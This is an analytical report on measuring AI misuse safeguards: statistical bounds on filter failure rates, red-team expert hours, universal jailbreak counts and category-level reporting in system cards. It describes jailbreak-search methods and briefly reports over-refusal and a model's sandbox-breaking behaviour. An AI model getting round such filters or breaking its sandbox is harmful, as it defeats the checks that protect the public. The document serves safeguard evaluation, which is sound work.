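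Between direct tests, the stand-in can help testers decide when to run the next one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest something similar for uplift, with cheap benchmark scores used to forecast the results of expensive human trials, and the trials reserved for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a set threshold. A large change in the stand-in's failure rate would be a good reason to test the serious category directly. A new dedicated safeguard should also prompt a direct test, even if the stand-in's failure rate hasn't changed, because the stand-in may not reflect the safeguard's effect.

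If only a government body or a specialist laboratory can test the target category, the tester can send that organization the attack methods and the list of filter versions. The organization can apply the same attacks to its own secret requests and return only the number of attempts and failures for each version, so the tester never needs to see a dangerous question or answer. The result would be more convincing if the tester wrote down the prediction beforehand and gave the organization a copy.

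A tester could also use public results. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes direct tests on weapons and cyber risks, with one set of technically specific requests and another in which the harmful intent is more explicit. The tester could run fraud requests on the same models and compare the results. However, the attacks and the effort would also have to match, and the developers might have changed their safeguards since the published tests.

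If nobody can provide target results, the tester has to argue from how the developer built the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows a less dangerous proxy if the developer can justify it, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards as thoroughly on the proxy as on the real route to harm. This argument is reasonable but weaker than comparing results, because equal training may not produce equal protection. The guard models that Kang and colleagues tested used the same parameters for every topic, yet their performance varied widely between topics.

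In 2024 comments on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society warned that success on a proxy goal may not predict success on the real one. They wanted developers to state this uncertainty clearly and to consult outside experts when results are ambiguous, because a developer's own staff have an incentive to choose the interpretation that implies the least risk. Staff have a lot of freedom to do this when no one has tested whether the stand-in predicts the serious category.

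### Whether anyone has validated a stand-in for safety filters

A brief search found no published study that has tested in this way, across a range of safety filters, whether results on an easy category predict results on a serious one. A longer search might find one, and developers may have run such tests privately.

The closest published result comes from *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compared models' rankings on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The benchmarks have different categories and one has twice as many requests, but the rankings were almost identical, with the same models at the top and bottom under all three attacks. Both benchmarks mix many kinds of harm, however, so this shows only that one broad average can predict another. Within a single model, a measure of robustness based on computing effort varied about threefold between categories.

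*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* compared pairs of models to see whether they were weak in the same categories. Most were, and some pairs of very different size had correlations above 0.9. But the correlation was only 0.33 between two large models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and −0.13 between Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The study treats these figures as exploratory because each is based on just five categories. They also don't show whether a model's score in one category predicts its score in another, since two models can both be weaker on cybercrime than on misinformation even if scores on one don't predict scores on the other.

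Maple and colleagues may already have the data for a first attempt. If they broke down their results by both model and hazard, someone could calculate how well a model's results on one hazard predict its results on the others. The estimate would be rough, because it would rest on eight open-weight models and an error-prone grader, and it would be weak evidence about commercial systems with dedicated safeguards. Testing those systems would require developers to provide several versions of a filter, some with the dedicated safeguard switched off.

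## Dividing the test budget and reporting by category

A tester who can make 3,000 attacks on a filter and has ten harm categories to cover might make 300 attacks in each. Even if the filter blocks all 3,000, the failure rate in each category may not be zero. A filter that fails once in every 500 attacks on average would still block all 300 attacks in a given category about 55% of the time.

### What 300 blocked attacks show

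If the true failure rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of n blocks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 300 attacks the bound is 1%, so the tester can report that the failure rate in each category is probably below that.

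Pooling all ten categories gives 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, but this figure applies only to the average across the categories. An average of 0.1% could mean that one category fails 1% of the time and the other nine never fail. The pooled figure therefore adds nothing to what the tester already knew about any single category from its own 300 attacks.

Pooling is more misleading once failures appear. If the filter fails on 20% of attacks in one category and on none in the other nine, the tester sees 60 failures in 3,000 attempts and reports 2%. A reader would think the filter is fairly good in every category and miss the one where it often fails.

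Reporting a separate bound for each category also creates more chances to be wrong. If all ten true rates were just above 1%, there would be a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one category would show no failures in its 300 attacks. A tester who wants to be 95% sure that all ten bounds hold should replace the 3 in the formula with about 5.3, which raises each bound to 1.8%.

### When the prompts are rewordings of each other

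The rule of three assumes that attacks are independent tests, but testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording. If the filter blocks one version of a template, it will probably block the others, so each extra version provides less information than an independent test would.

Suppose the 300 prompts in a category come from 30 templates with ten versions each. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the "design effect":

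effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. The 1 stands for the prompt itself, and (m − 1)ρ is its overlap with the other prompts from that template. If ρ is 0, the 300 prompts are worth 300. If ρ is 1, all ten versions always give the same result, and the 300 prompts are worth only 30.

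With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 prompts then give about as much information as 81 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.7%. The table shows other ways to write 300 prompts with the same correlation.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Effective number | Upper bound if nothing gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
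| 100 | 3 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 31 | 9.7% |

More rewordings can't make up for too few templates. With 30 templates and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same template, the effective sample size never exceeds 100 (30 / 0.3), even with a million rewordings. Writing new templates is therefore a better use of a tester's spare time.

The 3.7% is approximate because the correction describes how clustering affects the spread of an estimate, and is somewhat crude when applied to a test with no failures. The beta-binomial, a standard model of clustered failures, gives about 2.3% with the same correlation. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, and has to estimate it from an older or weaker version of the filter.

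### Attackers who adapt

These bounds describe attacks drawn at random from the tester's own collection, which is not how a real attacker chooses them. Suppose one attack method in 10,000 defeats the filter on almost every request in a category. A tester who tries 300 methods at random has a 3% chance of finding it, and will probably report, correctly, that the filter blocks more than 99% of attacks. An attacker who searches until they find that method will then succeed nearly every time, and so will anyone they share it with.

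FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* shows the size of this gap. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains of weapons and cyber misuse. The testers combined common attack techniques either at random or with expert guidance.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
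|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

A bound based on random attacks on Gemini would have been almost no guide to what a skilled person could do. Even with the two clean results, the rule of three means that up to 0.3% of random combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI estimates that its techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 of them could work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and these attacks are often more powerful.

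### Measuring expert hours

Counting attempts suits harms that happen one at a time. Each insult from a chatbot does separate damage, and most people who receive one weren't trying very hard to get it. For biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, a patient attacker needs only one method that works repeatedly, so the time an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure. AISI measured this for one model and found times of ten minutes and five hours.

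The method needs firm rules because "an hour of expert effort" is a vague measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which AISI wrote with researchers from Redwood Research and elsewhere, recommends hiring contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and paying them a bonus for success. The contractors should have at least the access, information and money that a real attacker would have, and they should hold no shares in the developer, since shareholders might prefer not to delay a release. The developer should drop contractors who do much worse than their colleagues.

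Some safeguards, such as account bans, make testing hours hard to count. If the developer keeps banning accounts, testers spend their time opening new ones and find fewer jailbreaks. The proposed solution is to leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have lost one, and add a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

The results should also include testers who fail. Suppose five experts spend 40 hours each, or 200 hours in total, and find nothing. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour, the rule of three puts that chance below 3 / 200, or 1.5%, which means an average of at least 67 hours per jailbreak. But the chance is hardly constant, since experts learn as they go and also run out of ideas. And 67 hours is not much protection for a public product, because a hundred hobbyists trying for an hour each would exceed it.

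Expert time is expensive, so it makes sense to save it for categories where one discovery could do great damage. Cheaper automated attacks can help choose among them. For the two models that FAR.AI broke, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks across domains had a rank correlation of 0.93. Experts mostly succeeded more often in the same domains where random attacks had worked. That figure comes from only ten model-domain pairs, and random attacks gave no such guidance for the two models that resisted them.

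### From hours to risk

A result of "20 hours" is still not enough for a developer to decide whether to release the model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the missing step as choosing a measure of the safeguards and a threshold that corresponds to an acceptable level of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example safety case is an attempt at the missing step.

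Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that represents the route to harm. Each member of the red team then tries to get answers, and a grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards). The result is a curve for each person, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour. The developer combines the curves and uses them to estimate how much the safeguards slow down an attacker:

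P_post(r/Q + E(r)) = P_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the number of requests, Q is how many an attacker can use per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. P_pre is the chance of causing the harm after a given time without safeguards, and P_post is the chance with them. In words, safeguards make attackers reach the same point later, and some will have given up by then.

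For example, suppose an attack needs 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If the red team estimates from its curves that getting past the filter 60 times adds another 30 days, the attack takes 50. Suppose also that ten people a year make a serious attempt. Four of them would persist for 20 days but only one for 50, and 5% of those who persist long enough succeed. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.2 a year to 0.05. If 0.02 would have succeeded without any AI, the model with safeguards adds 0.03 a year. Multiplying this by the expected damage per success gives a risk to compare with the threshold.

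A universal jailbreak would invalidate this estimate, because after the initial search each further answer takes almost no extra time. In the safety case, the developer therefore also promises to test before release, keep the red team working afterwards, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. In one simulation, the risk took about three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough, though it might not be under other assumptions.

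How the developer scores categories also affects the result. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* lets testers fulfil requests in any order in its main version, so they will start with the easiest. Suppose they obtain all 40 answers about acquiring materials and none of the 20 about production. By a simple count, they have two thirds of what an attacker needs, but those answers alone wouldn't let an attacker produce the weapon. The paper also describes an alternative that scores testers by the lowest number of requests fulfilled in any category, which pushes them to work on every stage.

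It also suggests a stand-in for harms that take too many forms to test. The stand-in is a task in the same domain that is especially easy to get help with, such as writing malware that closely resembles ordinary software. Such a task should meet NIST's condition that a proxy be no harder than the real harm, so a pass is informative. But the developer needs evidence or expert judgement that the task is the easiest.

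The paper calls the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody knows how many people a year would attempt a biological attack, or how long they would persist. The approach also works badly for harms that need only a few answers or happen within days, because the developer would have no time to react. Its main benefit may be making developers write down their guesses about these parameters, so others can dispute them.

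### Extrapolating from a small test to deployment

A popular chatbot receives so many requests that very rare failures will occur even without clever attackers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures from small tests that contained none.

A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request that it refuses once might succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given request produces the forbidden behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate this by sending the request many times, or sometimes by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer. Two requests that each failed in a single test may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a thousand and one in a billion.

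The forecast concerns the worst requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n requests. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggest that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against log n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

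Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies log p by the same fraction, where p is the probability that the worst request succeeds on a single try. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 requests has an exponent of about −2.7 and succeeds once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 succeeds once in 60. A test of 1,000 requests with one try each would almost certainly have found nothing.

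Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 requests for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

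Many small risks can also add up. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of n requests, each sent once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 requests that each have a one in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%, although no single request looks dangerous.

The method has serious limits for testing safety filters. It assumes that requests after release resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Their forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, while a large chatbot may handle billions a day. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is much easier than judging whether an answer would work. The models, from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, are also old.

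It also takes far more attempts than the whole budget of 3,000. Sending 100 requests 100 times each takes 10,000 attempts and yields a forecast for only one category. The tail of the fraud results gives no information about the tail in biology. A developer can avoid many of these attempts by reading the model's internal probabilities, but an outside tester usually can't.

### Rules for dividing the effort

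Equal shares are a poor use of 3,000 attempts, since a 1% bound is more than anyone needs for mild insults and not enough for nerve agents. A better division might look like this:

| Use | Attempts | Upper bound if no failures occur |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravest categories | 600 each | 0.5% |
| One easy category, as an alarm | 300 | 1% |
| Six other categories | 100 each | 3% |
| Harmless neighbours of the three gravest | 100 each | 3% |

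**Grave categories should get more of the test budget, but every category should get some.** Halving a bound on the failure rate takes twice as many attempts, so tight bounds soon require a lot of testing. A high failure rate can be detected with far fewer. If the filter fails on 20% of attacks in a category, 20 independent attempts will miss this only about 1% of the time. For the gravest categories, the tester should also set aside money for expert hours, because another 600 automated attempts wouldn't replace them.

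**Testing one easy-to-test category on every release can show when the filter has changed.** Suppose the filter normally fails on 12 of 300 fraud attacks, or 4%. An alarm set at 20 failures would go off by chance in about 2% of releases, and about 83% of the time if the true failure rate had doubled. The tester should use the same prompts and grader each time, because otherwise the alarm may only be detecting a change in the test.

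Such changes do happen between releases. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. A test on an easy category is much less informative when it shows no change, as with a pass on any easy substitute for a harder test.

**The tester should keep some categories secret from the developer.** If the filter fails on 2 of 100 attacks in a category the developer knew about and 15 of 100 in a comparable secret one, the better result probably reflects preparation. Reporting on a secret category reveals it, so the tester needs to replace these categories from time to time. Every developer already knows that biological weapons will be tested, so for that category the tester has to hide the specific subjects and requests instead.

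**Tests of grave requests should include similar but harmless ones.** Otherwise, a developer can improve its score by blocking the whole subject. Counting blocks in ordinary use is not an adequate substitute. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be true, but the drop in blocks alone can't show it, since a filter that had become worse at spotting attacks would also block less.

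The overall drop was about 55%. If cybersecurity and biology account for all the blocks, then about three quarters of them were in cybersecurity (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%). The combined figure therefore mostly reflects cybersecurity, and a reader who applied it to biology would have overestimated the drop there, which was 40%.

### GovAI's recommendations on reporting

In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation known as GovAI, proposed how developers should report on one grave category. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

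1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the false positive rate on harmless prompts.
2. Standardise reports of robustness, including how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. Specify how the requirements become stricter as the model gives more help with biology, even within one official level of capability.
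5. Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards when new findings emerge.
6. Introduce special access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever the company relaxes restrictions for those researchers.

The breakdown in the first recommendation would have shown the gap in BioTIER's most serious set, which overall refusal rates hid. Breaking results down by domain matters too. When FAR.AI compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, while the other four domains stayed about the same or got worse. A single total would have hidden the improvement in biology, where failure might do the most harm.

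How the model performs after someone bypasses the safeguards matters just as much. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. A test with safeguards gives only a lower bound on the harm, because a better attack may appear later. Even a strong filter needs constant attention if the unprotected model has a lot of dangerous knowledge, while a weak filter on a model with none is a warning about future models.

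Readers have to check whether a report tests the model's capabilities or its safety filter. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, so the high scores measure what the model can do, not what the public can get from it. The STREAM reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, so a company could follow it fully and still report little about its filter.

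The third recommendation fits how companies now sell their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strict cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, so a failure rate for "the model" would be meaningless. When Fable blocks a request, an older Claude model answers instead, so a tester who counts every block as a success for the filter would miss any harmful answer from the older model.

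GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are incomplete, since current tests focus on the model and neglect account controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a way to combine all of these into "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a product is adequately protected against a given kind of attacker. Levels would be easy for a regulator to use, but they could bring back the problem with pooling, because strong account checks might raise the score enough to hide a weak biology classifier. Basing the level on the weakest necessary protection, and publishing the separate results next to it, would be safer.

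### Reading a system card by category

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) shows how far a current report meets these standards. Its executive summary compares the model with earlier ones in several categories of harm.

| Category | Reported result | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, over several turns | Better than Claude Opus 5 | The model handles these conversations better |
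| Surveillance and influence operations, over several turns | Worse than Claude Opus 5 | There is a fault to investigate, but no sign of weakness on weapons |
| Illegal substances, single requests | The main reason for a slightly lower rate of harmless responses | There was a small decline in one area, not a general one |
| Child safety and mental health | Comparable to Claude Opus 5 | Any change was too small to stand out |
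| Election integrity | Slightly lower, within the margin of error | The test can't show whether anything changed |
| Cyberattacks | Safeguards comparably robust to those of Claude Fable 5.1 | The claim is only as good as the evidence for Fable 5.1 |

The breakdown is valuable because results improved for biological weapons but got worse for surveillance and influence operations, and an average could have shown no change. A tester who had used surveillance as a stand-in for biological weapons would have got the direction of the change wrong. Including multi-turn conversations is also useful, since most benchmarks omit them.

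The summary mostly gives the direction of change rather than failure rates, though, so it can't be used to estimate how often the filter fails. "Comparable" can also hide a slow decline. If a release still counts as comparable when its failure rate is 10% higher than the last one's, the rate could be 61% higher after five releases. Comparing every release with one fixed older version as well as its predecessor would reveal this.

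For biology, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Earlier tests of those classifiers are therefore relevant, but Opus 5.5 is a new model, and its trained refusals may fail on different requests. Following GovAI's third recommendation would mean testing the model and classifiers together, as people use them.

The tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, have the opposite problem. Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious requests least often. These results are useful for understanding trained refusal and clearly show its trade-off with over-refusal, but they don't show how often a malicious request would succeed against the finished product.

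Some reports cover false positives, but again mostly in relative terms. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refuses harmless requests, and that the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it works to reduce wrongful blocks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, its cyber safeguards caused fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 at launch, but still intervened more often than those of Opus 5. A security professional choosing between the models would want to know how many harmless requests in a thousand each one blocks.

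Both summaries also state that Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in cybersecurity. This claim depends more than the others on how much effort testers put into searching. If skilled testers spent 2,000 hours, the rule of three would suggest an average of at least 667 hours per discovery, subject to the same doubts about a constant chance of success. If they spent 20 hours, it would suggest an average of at least about seven. To make such a claim useful, a developer should state alongside it how many people searched, for how long and with what access.
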